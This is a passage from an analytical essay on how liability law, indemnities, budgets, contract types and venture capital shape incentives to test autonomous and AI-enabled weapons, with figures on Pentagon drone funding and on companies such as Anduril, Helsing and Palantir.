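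Congress could still change the result. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) lists options ranging from restoring the old immunity by statute to abolishing combat pre-emption for contractors. Immunity would have a precedent, since Congress has protected contractors that carry out atomic weapons tests.

### When the government agrees to pay

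A contractor with no defence in court may still have an indemnity, a promise that the government will cover its losses. The main legal basis for these indemnities is Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958. The standard contract clause, in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (1984), commits the government to paying outsiders' claims for death, injury and property damage. It applies only to risks the contract defines as "unusually hazardous or nuclear", and only to losses insurance does not cover. The company pays its own insurance deductible.

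Contractors get this protection only if officials approve the clause and define the risk in the contract, and the head of the agency must find each payment just and reasonable. A separate statute, *Section 3861* of the US Code's title on the armed forces, allows similar protection in military research contracts. Either law could cover an autonomous weapon if officials chose to call its risks unusually hazardous.

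Once the clause applies, a company keeps its cover for claims by anyone other than the government, even if its directors cause a disaster through wilful misconduct. It loses cover only for damage to its own property and for claims by the government.

An indemnity is far better for victims than the *Boyle* defence, which can leave them with nothing, because the indemnity gives them a payer richer than any company. But it is just as bad for the incentive to test. In the last row of the table, the firm pays a $50 million deductible and nothing more, so the $30 million tests are worth $25,000 to it.

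### Proposals to make someone pay

A statute could narrow the defence for AI by withholding it for any learned behaviour that no official had examined. Another could extend the duty to warn to dangers a company would have found by competent testing, so that companies no longer benefit from not knowing about them. Boyle's father proposed a similar limit to the justices. It would have protected a contractor that took a substantial part in the design only if it had warned of the risks and told the government about safer alternatives. Scalia rejected it partly because it might discourage companies from helping with design. That worry carries less weight for AI, since the companies already do most of the design.

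Other proposals would make the state liable. In 2016 the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued for "war torts". She observed that an autonomous weapon could commit a serious violation of the laws of war without anyone intending it, so nobody would be guilty of a crime. She proposed that the state that used the weapon should have to compensate the victims. A large state can pay far more than $20 billion, so this proposal largely avoids the limit set by a firm's wealth. But the officials who rushed the weapon would be spending taxpayers' money, not their own, and no court can reliably make a powerful state pay. The supplier would bear the cost only if the state passed it on, which a state that has indemnified the supplier has promised not to do.

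Compulsory insurance would make a company pay, through its premiums, for the risk of damage greater than its assets could cover. If the law in the example required $60 billion of cover, a premium that matched the risk would be $60 million without the tests and $30 million with them, so the saving would pay for the tests. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) makes the general case for insuring AI, though not weapons in particular. It cites owners of commercial buildings who installed new roofs after insurers raised premiums in disaster-prone areas.

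Insurers can price roof failures because they have seen thousands of them, but they have never seen a war started by an AI weapon. Tomei and colleagues themselves list obstacles to insuring AI: insurers cannot see inside the models, and many customers rely on the same few models, so one fault could produce claims from many of them at once. Military secrecy makes the models even harder to inspect, and ordinary commercial policies exclude war. An insurer that cannot tell a tested weapon from an untested one will charge the same for both, which removes the contractor's incentive to test. That incentive also disappears if the government reimburses the premium regardless of its size.

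Making indemnity conditional on safety work is the proposal that requires the least institutional change. Officials could refuse to include an indemnity clause in a contract unless the company had run agreed tests and shared the results. If a company cheated, the government could pay the victims and then recover the money from the company.

But the $20 billion firm would decline this offer if it looked only at averages. Without tests or indemnity, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing everything, which is an average loss of $20 million, and the tests cost $30 million. The offer starts to work for firms worth more than $30 billion, or for smaller ones whose owners would pay more than the average loss to avoid ruin. It also works only while the firm can lose in court, because a firm that is already protected has no reason to pay for indemnity.

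### Would companies refuse or charge more?

Defenders of the current law reply that companies facing these costs would stop supplying the armed forces or raise their prices. Scalia relied on this argument in *Boyle*, and Alito made a version of it in *Hencely*. Five days after the *Hencely* decision, Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defence contractors were poised to reconsider their pricing and approach to risk.

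Liability would probably raise weapon prices, which is part of its purpose. A weapon that might cause a disaster costs society more than its purchase price, and a buyer who has to pay some of that extra cost may choose a safer weapon. This works only if making a weapon safer lowers its price. If firms were liable for the full $1 trillion in damages, tests and expected damages would add $530 million to the cost of the tested weapon, while expected damages would add $1 billion to the cost of the untested one, so the careful firm could charge less. When no firm can lose more than $20 billion, the added cost is $40 million for the tested weapon and $20 million for the untested one, so the careless firm wins the contract with a lower price.

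The more serious worry is that companies would refuse to sell weapons, and there is little evidence on whether they would. Companies sold weapons before 1988, but several appeals courts had already recognised some form of the defence by then, so those years do not clearly show what companies would do without it. An average loss of $20 million should not drive a firm out of a large market, but a chance of ruin might, especially when no insurer will cover it.

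If stricter liability drives some companies out of the market, dangerous work could also shift to the firms it deters least. A start-up worth $200 million can lose only $200 million, so in the example the tests are worth $100,000 to it. A large company could get much the same result by putting its riskiest work into a small subsidiary, unless courts made the parent pay.

Liability works much better for smaller accidents. Suppose the same $30 million of tests would also halve a 1 in 10 chance of a $1 billion accident, such as a drone swarm striking a friendly base. That would reduce expected damages by $50 million, and the $20 billion firm can pay the damages in full. If the law holds it responsible, it will run the tests to reduce the risk of the accident, which will also reduce the risk of the disaster.

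This helps only to the extent that the same tests catch both faults. A classifier that mistakes friendly aircraft for missiles could cause a single shootdown or start a flash war, and ordinary testing might find that fault. But testing one side's weapons would not show how they and an enemy's weapons react to each other, and there are no small accidents of that kind for a company to pay for.

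## How defence budgets and contracts reward speed

Contractors seldom pay for a disaster, but they do have to win orders, and American military budgets and contracts often favour the company that has a product ready first. Congress has resisted the largest recent request for drone money, but the contract rules still favour speed when the budget is smaller.

### From a request to a company's revenue

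Defence money reaches a company in steps. The president requests a sum. The NDAA, the yearly defence policy law, authorises programmes and recommends an amount for each, but a separate appropriations act provides the money. The Pentagon then commits it by signing contracts, and the company earns revenue as it delivers. News reports usually quote the request, which is the least certain of these figures.

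For fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems. It was the first budget to give autonomy its own section, according to a senior official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. The request included $9.4 billion for aircraft and $1.7 billion for surface vessels, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. But the total includes remotely operated aircraft, which means much of it is unrelated to AI weapons.

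It is also hard to tell how much of the $13.4 billion Congress approved, because Congress votes on each budget entry separately and the money is spread across hundreds of them (Sherman, 2025, *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*). Writing for the Brennan Center, Ayoub (2026) says in *The Business of Military AI* that the Pentagon has been spending "tens of billions of dollars" to adopt new technologies. That is plausible, but any such total depends heavily on what one counts.

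### The drone request for 2027

Most of the next request was for one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which tests drones and the software that coordinates them. The group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much. That would appear to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

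Despite the group's name, a lot of this money would buy things other than autonomous weapons. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, breaks down $53.6 billion of the money: $16.9 billion for uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion for defences against drones, $13.5 billion for supplying troops under attack, $4.5 billion for drones that work together, and $4.3 billion for support systems and staff.

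Only $1 billion of the request was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting budget chief, said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) that reconciliation money gave the department more freedom over when to commit it and suited one-time increases and fast-changing technology. Congress had already provided about $152 billion for defence through reconciliation in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026).

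It had not worked again by early December 2026, when the group's funding stood as follows.

| Source of money | Amount for the group | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 budget | $225.9 million | Received |
| 2027 request, regular budget | $1 billion | Requested |
| 2027 request, reconciliation | $53.6 billion | Requested, but Congress has passed no bill |
| House appropriators' bill, June 2026 | $1 billion | Approved in committee, not law |
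| Senate appropriators' bill, November 2026 | An additional $3 billion | Released, not law |

The Senate Appropriations Committee's figure, from *Defense, 2027*, is presumably on top of the $1 billion in the regular request. Even with both amounts, the group would get about $4 billion, or 7 percent of what the Pentagon wanted.

The reconciliation bill met Republican resistance well before the midterm elections. In July the House adopted, by two votes, a budget plan with room for $60 billion in defence money instead of $350 billion, and the Senate did not vote on a plan before the elections (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*). Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. House Republicans then told Santaliz (2026), in *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*, that the $350 billion package had no chance of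 passing without spending cuts elsewhere.

The regular bills were also unfinished. The House had passed its NDAA in July, but there was no final version. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that the Senate's Republican leader took a first step towards a package combining the NDAA with a stopgap on December 3, eight days before government funding was due to lapse. The White House was preparing for a stopgap lasting until March 31, 2027, according to *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), by the law firm Akin. Stopgaps mostly repeat the previous year's spending, so unless Congress makes an exception, the group would keep spending at roughly its old rate of $225.9 million a year. The exceptions Akin describes include missile defence, submarines and a battleship, but not drones.

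This fits poorly with a simple version of the iron triangle, because the armed forces wanted the money and companies stood to gain from it, yet a Congress controlled by the president's own party did not provide it. But the appropriators objected mainly to the method. House appropriators called it "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The Senate Appropriations Committee argued in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that one-time money undercuts the stable signals that lead companies to invest in research and factories. The appropriators wanted a steadier incentive to build, and their $3 billion is still 13 times what the group received the year before.

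Older products did better. The same Senate bill adds about $4.1 billion for 25 extra F-35 fighters, more than it adds for the whole drone group. House appropriators added money for Black Hawk helicopters and the E-7 radar aircraft, both of which the Pentagon had wanted to cut back. The iron triangle would predict this, since these aircraft already have factories, workers and legislators who support them, though some of the purchases may also make military sense. Political influence over the budget does not always speed up AI weapons, and here it may have helped products that compete with them for funding.

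The Pentagon has been slow to spend reconciliation money, even though this money might seem to reward speed because a company with a finished product can claim a share before the fund runs out. The Senate committee found that the Pentagon had committed only half of the 2025 money after almost a year, a slower rate than for ordinary appropriations. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2025 law also lacked the usual document linking each provision to a budget line, which makes it harder for outsiders to see what the money bought.

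### From prototype to production

Suppose the Army wants software that lets one soldier direct twenty drones. It could buy it like this:

1. Officials publish a short description of the problem, and companies respond with brief proposals and demonstrations.
2. The Army signs an other transaction agreement for a prototype with one or more of them. This form of contract is exempt from most federal procurement rules, including many on cost records. The law generally requires that a small business or a company new to defence work take a significant part, or that the companies pay at least a third of the cost.
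3. If a company completes its prototype successfully, the Army may give it the production contract without a new competition, provided that it held a competition for the prototype.
4. The Army gives the software its own continuing budget line, which makes it a programme of record. Officers then plan around it, and someone has to make a case for ending it.

Companies compete at the start, when officials know least about how the products will behave. A rival that offers safer software two years later may have no chance to compete. A weak product can also reach production if the agreement sets an easy test for success.

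Officials can preserve competition by paying several companies at once. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to prototype military uses of their models. This costs more at first, but it lets the Pentagon compare the results before it depends on any of the companies.

The missile start-up Castelion shows how much a company can gain from getting through the prototype stage. Its Blackbeard is a hypersonic missile, not an AI weapon, but the incentive would be the same for an AI weapon. In April 2026 the Navy awarded Castelion $105 million to continue fitting the missile to a fighter, The Cipher Brief reports. In May the Pentagon promised to sign a two-year contract for at least 500 missiles a year once Blackbeard passed its tests, and said it was seeking authority to buy more than 12,000 over five years. An official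 put the price at under $500,000 each. At that price, the minimum order of 1,000 missiles would be worth up to about $500 million, and 12,000 missiles up to about $6 billion.

Tying the order to tests is good practice, since Castelion gets no production contract if the missile fails. But the company is paying for its own factory expansion in the meantime, so every month of testing brings costs without missile sales. This gives it a strong reason to want the tests short.

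### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to recognise objects in drone video. Google withdrew after an employee protest in 2018, and Palantir became the main supplier of what is now the Maven Smart System.

In May 2024 the Army awarded Palantir a five-year contract for Maven worth up to $480 million. The Pentagon's announcement recorded only one bid and called the software a prototype, seven years after the project began. This was an ordinary fixed-price contract under which the military places orders as it needs them, not an other transaction agreement. In May 2025, with demand growing, the Army modified the contract to raise the ceiling by $795 million, to almost $1.3 billion, so rivals could not bid for the larger sum.

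These are ceilings, and Palantir earns only what the military orders. The same is true of a separate agreement from the summer of 2025, in which the Army combined 75 contracts into one worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The Army expected volume discounts, a real benefit of buying from one supplier.

In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a programme of record across the armed forces by the end of September. An intelligence agency had given its own part of Maven that status in 2023.

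The Army raised the ceiling on Maven's contract in 2025, a year after the Pentagon's poor accuracy figures for it became public. This doesn't show that the military bought a bad product. Officers may have wanted more of Maven because it saved them time, and it does much more than recognise objects.

### What each kind of contract rewards

Suppose a company has a contract for software that will cost about $200 million to develop. The company is considering another round of tests, which would cost $30 million and which the contract does not require.

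Under a cost-based contract, the government pays the company's allowable costs plus an agreed fee, say $15 million. If officials agree to extra tests, the government pays for them and the company still earns its $15 million, so it has no financial reason to skip them. It also has little reason to hurry, because a delay keeps its engineers employed at public expense.

Under a fixed-price contract for $215 million, the company expects the same $15 million profit, but the extra tests would turn it into a $15 million loss. The company makes more money by keeping costs down and skipping any test the contract doesn't require. Critics of waste usually prefer this kind of contract, but it gives the company less reason to test voluntarily.

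Officials can solve this by writing the tests into a fixed-price contract, so that every bidder includes them in its price. But they then have to know in advance which tests matter, which is hard to judge for a machine-learning system. Fixed prices can also cause large losses when nobody can predict the cost of development. Boeing has lost more than $7 billion on the Air Force's KC-46 refuelling aircraft, which it agreed to develop under a contract that capped what the government would pay.

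Defence technology start-ups usually sell finished products at a set price. A serious argument for this model is that taxpayers do not pay for the failures. But testing is expensive and delays a start-up's first sale, and the company has to pay its staff while it waits. Once the software works, each additional user costs the company very little, so it gains a great deal if the software spreads through the armed forces early.

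For manufacturers of cheap drones, the time testing takes matters much more than its price. The Army announced in December 2025 that $1 billion would pay for about 340,000 small drones over two years, or roughly $2,900 each. If the drones all shared one design, $30 million of tests would add only about $90 to the price of each, while a six-month delay could lose the manufacturer the whole order.

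### Why a supplier is hard to replace

Winning a contract early matters more because the military cannot easily switch suppliers later, partly for legal reasons. If the government paid for all of the software's development, it can generally use the code as it likes and give it to another contractor. If the company paid, the government gets much narrower rights, and for commercial software it usually accepts terms close to the company's standard licence. Start-ups therefore usually keep control of their code.

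The other advantages of an established program are practical. Thousands of people have learned its interface, other systems send it data in the format it uses, and security officials have approved it for secret networks. A competitor has to reproduce all of this, often without access to the details of how the existing system connects to others.

Suppose a rival offers equally good software for $70 million, but switching would cost another $50 million in retraining, new connections and new approvals. The military would save money by switching only if the current supplier charged more than $120 million. The cost of switching also protects a faulty product, because officers who already depend on a system will tolerate problems they would never accept in a new one.

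With open interfaces, every drone and program exchanges data in a published format, so the military can more cheaply replace one part and keep the others. American law has required open interfaces for major weapons programmes since January 2019, but an official of the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, says the Pentagon is lagging, according to Defense Daily's *House Appropriators Unveil $1.07 Trillion FY '27 Defense Bill*. Both versions of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act would also give the Pentagon more rights to suppliers' intellectual property so that it can repair what it buys, the law firm Holland & Knight writes in Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

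General-purpose AI models should be easier to replace, since a program can often send the same question to a different company's model, but dropping Anthropic in 2026 proved harder than the Pentagon's order suggested. After a dispute with the company, the Pentagon told the armed services to stop using Anthropic's products. At a hearing in May, Senator Elissa Slotkin said that all the services were using Anthropic and had about two months left to remove it. According to The Cipher Brief, the White House chief of staff then overruled the Pentagon on the National Security Agency's contract. The agency may have been unable to do without the model, or may simply have preferred it.

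### The case for buying faster

Reformers answer, with good examples, that delay also kills people. In February 2005, Marine commanders in western Iraq urgently requested 1,169 vehicles built to withstand mines and roadside bombs. The Pentagon did not make such vehicles its top priority until May 2007. In the meantime, roadside bombs killed hundreds of Americans, many of them in lightly armoured vehicles.

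The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan later concluded that replacing lightly armoured vehicles had saved lives, but that the heaviest and most expensive replacements did no better than vehicles with medium armour. The Pentagon could therefore have prevented many of those deaths by buying something cheaper sooner. The example is weaker support for rushing an AI weapon, because a faulty one could attack the wrong people, a risk that an underperforming armoured vehicle does not pose.

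Drones make the argument for speed more urgent. In Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*, the strategist Benjamin Jensen points to $100,000 drones that destroy radars worth millions, and says a drone can hold a front-line position in place of a soldier. An army that takes five years to buy a defence against current drones will face different ones by the time it arrives.

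On November 7, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an overhaul of military buying that put speed of delivery first. New "portfolio acquisition executives" took charge of groups of related weapons and could give up some performance for earlier delivery. Hegseth told buyers to look first for commercial products and to accept a good-enough weapon now rather than wait for a perfect one. Contracts were to pay more for early delivery, and the Pentagon would judge its officials partly on delivery times.

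The overhaul also calls for open interfaces and at least two qualified sources through early production, which should reduce dependence on one supplier. The incentives for officials are more worrying, because a late delivery counts against them at once, while a fault nobody tested for may not appear until someone else has the job. Independent testers could correct for this, but Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's operational testing office earlier that year.

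At the hearing in May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst said that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace that its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, was "not designed to contemplate". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, agreed that the directive needed updating and expected it to change more often. He did not say whether the changes would make it stricter.

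### Did speed deliver? The Replicator test

The Pentagon started Replicator to show that it could buy autonomous weapons quickly. In August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, mainly to deter China. The Pentagon sought about $500 million a year for Replicator.

By its August 2025 deadline, Replicator had delivered hundreds of systems instead of the thousands planned. The Wall Street Journal reported a series of test failures the following month, and in late 2025 the Pentagon moved the programme to Special Operations Command, according to DroneXL (2026). The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group is its successor.

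Critics can say that a political deadline led the Pentagon to choose products that were not ready. Supporters can say that hundreds of new systems in two years is quick for an organisation that often takes ten, and that testing found faults before a war, as it was meant to. Both are probably partly right. The deadline got officials to choose products quickly, but it could not give small companies large factories or make drones from different makers work together.

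Replicator is therefore poor evidence that faster buying produces useful weapons, though it doesn't show that the haste made anyone less safe. Money was apparently not the program's only constraint, so there is reason to doubt that its successor could have spent $54.6 billion well. The Army's order for 340,000 drones will be a better test because the drones are simpler and the schedule is public. The schedule calls for tens of thousands in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027.

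## How venture capital changes what arms companies need

A company funded by venture capital has to hurry even when no contract rewards speed, because it spends its investors' money every month and must show growth before it can raise more. Critics argue that this pressure leads companies to sell poorly tested weapons. Defenders answer that investors now pay for experiments that taxpayers used to pay for.

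### Who pays before the first sale

A prime contractor usually develops a major weapon to order. The armed forces describe what they want, companies bid, and the government pays for most of the development. If the work runs late, the winner still has older products to sell. But the contractor builds what officers asked for, even if they asked for the wrong thing.

A venture-funded company builds its product first and has to find buyers before its money runs out. Suppose a start-up has $300 million and spends $15 million a month more than it earns. It will run out of money in 20 months, so after about 14 it has to ask investors for more, and they will want to see orders. Another six months of tests would then use up its last $90 million. A prime contractor with a cost-based contract could charge the government for the same delay.

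The two models overlap. *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* (Schwarz, 2025), a study of venture capital's influence on the armed forces, points out that Lockheed Martin and RTX run their own venture funds and that a start-up's first money often comes from government grants. A start-up that wins a large development contract also works much like a prime contractor on that project.

### Why investors need fast growth

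Pension funds, insurers and rich individuals put money into a venture fund, and its managers have roughly ten years to invest it and pay it back with a profit. The fund gets its money out when a company it has invested in lists on the stock market or a larger company buys it. Most of the investments fail or do only moderately well. Schwarz cites an estimate that 6 percent of deals produce 60 percent of the returns.

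Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of 100 start-ups and wants to turn its $1 billion into $3 billion. If six companies have to produce 60 percent of the $3 billion, they must return $1.8 billion, or $300 million each, which is 30 times what the fund paid. Nobody knows in advance which six will succeed, so the managers push every company to grow as if it were one of them. A sound business that doubles in value over ten years contributes little to the fund's target.

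Start-ups raise money every 12 to 18 months, and investors expect a higher valuation each time. Venture fund managers take 20 to 30 percent of the eventual gains, plus a yearly fee of 2 to 3 percent of the portfolio's value, or $20 million to $30 million on a $1 billion portfolio. Higher valuations increase that fee and help the managers raise their next fund, so they can benefit long before anyone learns how a weapon performs in a war.

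Small trial purchases do little for a venture-backed arms company, which needs an order big enough to fill a factory. It also needs more than one government as a customer, because a single legislature can block a budget. Anduril has sold to the Australian navy and is in early talks with Israel about interceptors at an estimated $50,000 each, according to Globes' *Israel in talks to buy drone interceptors from Anduril*. It opened an office in Tel Aviv in December 2026. Globes' *US defense-tech giant Anduril opens Tel Aviv office* (2026) reports that the company's president said it already had offices everywhere else with a significant defence industry. Prime contractors export too, but they can usually wait longer for a sale.

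Combat use is valuable to arms companies because it gives their engineers data and their sales staff better evidence than a demonstration. In *How VC is Busting the Military Industrial Complex* (2024), the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, expects venture-funded weapons to create demand for "battlefield testing grounds both at home and abroad". Ukraine is a poor example of companies creating that demand, since it badly wanted weapons after Russia invaded. But a company can still gain from sending an unfinished drone to a war, even if the drone doesn't help the soldiers who rely on it.

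### How much Anduril has to grow

Investors valued Anduril at $30.5 billion in June 2025 and at $61 billion in May 2026, when it raised $5 billion. Its revenue more than doubled in 2025, to $2.2 billion, according to CNA's *US defense firm Anduril raises $5 billion*. By October 2026 the company was valued at about $90 billion in an offer that let current and former employees sell up to about $1.3 billion of shares (Dina, 2026, *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May*).

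At a $90 billion valuation, investors are paying about $41 for each dollar of Anduril's 2025 revenue. They will pay much less per dollar once growth slows, and the growth Anduril needs depends on how much less. The ratios in the table are assumptions. Two dollars is roughly right for a large, established arms company, and six is generous for a company that investors see as partly a software business.

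| Company value per dollar of revenue | Revenue needed to be worth $90 billion | Yearly growth to get there by 2030 | Yearly growth to get there by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $45 billion | 83% | 35% |
| $4 | $22.5 billion | 59% | 26% |
| $6 | $15 billion | 47% | 21% |

Growing at these rates would only keep the company's value at $90 billion. For an investor who bought in October to triple their money by 2035, the company must be worth $270 billion. If it is valued at twice its revenue, it would need $135 billion in yearly sales, which requires growth of 51 percent a year.

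Anduril grew faster than any of these rates in 2025, when it doubled its revenue from $1.1 billion. If it kept doubling every year, it would pass $45 billion in less than five years, but doubling from $22 billion would take 20 times as much in new sales as it added in 2025, mostly from the same few governments. The Pentagon's total request for autonomy in fiscal 2026 was $13.4 billion. To reach $45 billion, Anduril would need much larger drone budgets, large exports, or work that now goes to prime contractors. It is already taking on other kinds of work. In October it announced a Navy shipyard contract worth up to $2.9 billion, more than its 2025 revenue.

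The $90 billion valuation is also less reliable than it looks. The employees' offer covered at most 1.4 percent of the company, so it shows what the keenest buyers would pay for a small piece. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, says that staying private keeps employees from being distracted by a moving share price. Staying private also leaves investors who think the price is too high with no easy way to push it down. Employees who sell now keep the money even if the expected growth never comes.

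### Helsing and the German approach

Helsing, a Munich company founded in 2021, is the nearest European equivalent. It makes the HX-2 strike drone and AI software for weapons, and is working on an uncrewed fighter. In July 2026 it raised $1.8 billion at a valuation of $18 billion, the largest round yet for a European defence start-up, according to Defense News' *Helsing raises $1.8 billion in Europe’s biggest defense-startup round* (2026). Its valuation had risen by about a third from the €12 billion reported in June 2025 (about $13.7 billion at the July 2026 exchange rate), while Anduril's had doubled.

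Investors in Helsing are also paying mostly for future orders. In February 2026 the German parliament's budget committee approved a €268 million contract for the HX-2, with options for another €1 billion. insider.gr's *Μεγαλύτερη αμυντική startup στην Ευρώπη η Helsing* reports that Helsing has a separate German contract worth €223 million for experimental combat software. Even if Germany takes up every option, the two contracts come to about €1.5 billion over several years, against a valuation of nearly €16 billion. Helsing has other customers, including Ukraine, so this total understates its sales.

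Shares in established arms makers have done worse. Rheinmetall, Germany's biggest, lost half its stock market value between January and July 2026, according to Abendzeitung's *US-Investoren pumpen 1,8 Milliarden Dollar in Münchner Firma*. Perhaps investors expect spending to shift from tanks and artillery to drones. Or perhaps private valuations are slower to fall, since a company that doesn't need money can delay its next funding round until investors are more optimistic.

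Germany has at least limited what it owes Helsing. Its firm orders cover only qualification, the process of proving that the drone is fit for service, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026). Further purchases need parliament's approval and depend on whether the technology is ready. The committee also gave an identical contract to Stark, a rival start-up whose Virtus drone does a similar job. Investors can therefore bet on a large order that the government has not promised.

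The German military is still in a hurry. UA.News' *German attack drones pass live-fire tests* reports that the military is developing, testing and qualifying the drones while it prepares to use them, and that it expects the first deliveries for training by the end of 2026. If a factory has already been built with the investors' money when qualification reveals a serious fault, legislators may find it hard to leave the factory idle.

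### Start-up drones in tests and in Ukraine

Some Ukrainian soldiers and experts criticised the first HX-2 deliveries for technical problems and poor effectiveness. Helsing says it has since used combat experience to upgrade the drone substantially. At a later exercise in Lithuania, under jamming like that at the Ukrainian front, the HX-2 did better than some American systems. One American reconnaissance drone could not work effectively, so the US Army used the HX-2 to find and follow targets as well as strike them, according to InternetUA's *Досвід війни в Україні допоміг німецьким виробникам дронів обійти США* (2026), which relays reporting by the German newspaper Die Welt.

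Sources in Ukraine's defence establishment told the military publisher Janes that operators had flown thousands of combat missions with Helsing's HX-2 since October 2025, and soldiers praised its resistance to jamming. Analysts at the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express warn that these claims are hard to verify, according to 24 Канал's *Альтернатива Starlink чи маркетинг*. The HX-2 has a radio link that does not depend on satellite terminals, and some experts suspect that Helsing is using Ukraine's trouble with speed limits on Starlink terminals to promote its products. That would be ordinary salesmanship, and the radio link may still be useful.

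In November 2026 the HX-2 drone passed German live-fire tests. Testers checked whether it hit the target they had chosen and whether the warhead worked. The procurement agency did not publish the number of launches or the success rate, so the drone could have passed with a hit rate of 60% or of 90%.

The evidence on American drones is thinner and mixed. 24 Канал reports that Ukrainian forces launched more than 10,000 American-made Hornet loitering munitions in the summer of 2026. An army probably wouldn't launch that many if they were useless, but an army short of weapons also uses mediocre ones, and not every launch hits its target. The test failures in the Pentagon's Replicator programme are evidence against American drones.

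Little of this evidence helps assess the risk of catastrophe. A drone that resists jamming very well can still attack the wrong vehicle. Hitting a tank in the German tests doesn't show whether the software would choose targets correctly by itself, because a person decides on each strike.

### González's argument

The anthropologist Roberto González set out the critics' case in a 2024 paper for the Watson Institute, *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley Are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex*. He argues that venture investors want rapid returns, which puts start-ups under pressure to design, produce and sell weapons quickly. Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a research project at Utrecht University, summarises him as saying that start-ups may then sell weapons without adequate testing, which could harm soldiers and civilians. The Watson Institute bases its forecast of ineffective and unsafe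 weapons on this argument, and the forecast covers large contractors as well as small ones.

Schwarz adds that the Pentagon used to tell suppliers what it needed and when, but technology companies and their financiers now try to set the pace, partly by lobbying. She quotes Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, telling an event held by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz that "moving fast and breaking things is necessary to win wars". Hicks excluded the law and the Constitution from the things to be broken. The remark shows that a senior official had adopted the investors' language, but Hicks may have wanted speed for her own reasons, chiefly concern about China.

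If González and Schwarz are right, venture capital funds have joined the iron triangle of Congress, the Pentagon and arms companies. A venture fund has to sell its shares within about ten years, while a prime contractor can earn money from one aircraft for forty.

The pressure they describe is real, but it does not necessarily lead to bad weapons. Investors know that a start-up whose drones keep crashing will struggle to raise its next round. Their interest in safety depends on how soon a fault would show. A fault that appears in one flight out of ten will ruin the company before they can sell, but they will almost certainly have sold before a fault with a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off a disaster does so. González's argument is therefore strongest for rare, severe failures, which combat experience is also least likely to reveal.

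### The defenders' case

Defenders of venture funding point out that investors, not taxpayers, pay for a start-up's failures. In a letter to investors quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anduril raises $5B in Series H funding, valuation soars to $61B*, Schimpf said that Anduril had more than doubled the number of systems it moved from development into large-scale production. He also presented its new factory, Arsenal-1, as the kind of investment that recent executive orders encourage in place of share buybacks. The letter is weak evidence of quality, but the factory is a real asset that private money helped build.

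As the defenders say, investors lose their money if a product does not sell, but they expect to be paid for taking that risk. In the example of the 100 start-ups, the successful ones have to earn back the losses on the failures. If their main customers are governments, much of that money will eventually come from taxpayers through higher prices or larger orders. The investors also do not take on the risk of a war, since they can lose only what they put in.

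Their second argument is that start-ups open a closed market. Schwarz herself writes that a handful of prime contractors dominated it for decades. Germany could pit Helsing against Stark because investors had financed both. But venture investors hope to own the company that wins the whole market, and successful start-ups often buy smaller ones. Some also work with the older firms, as Helsing does with Rheinmetall and Saab. Dassault Aviation led a $200 million funding round for the French start-up Harmattan AI. More companies are competing now, but it is too early to know whether they still will be in ten years.

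Better records could settle much of this dispute. Independent testers could run the same trials on similar weapons from start-ups and prime contractors, and publish the number of attempts along with the failures. If González is right, the start-ups' products should fail more often, especially in unusual conditions. Investigators could also compare the dates of tests and deliveries with the dates of funding rounds, to see whether companies cut testing short when they are low on cash. Checking the defenders' claim about cost would require prices from the second and third contracts, because a start-up can sell its first drones at a loss to win the market. If the defenders are right, those later prices should fall and several companies should still be bidding.

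## Lobbying, the revolving door and advice from interested parties

A start-up that needs a large order before its money runs out has good reason to get to know the people who write military budgets and sign contracts. It can pay lobbyists, donate to campaigns, hire retired officers, lend executives to the government or fund experts whom legislators consult. Established contractors do the same. In the United States, outsiders can count many of these contacts, but a contact only gives a company access, meaning a chance to make its case.

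### Lobbying and campaign money

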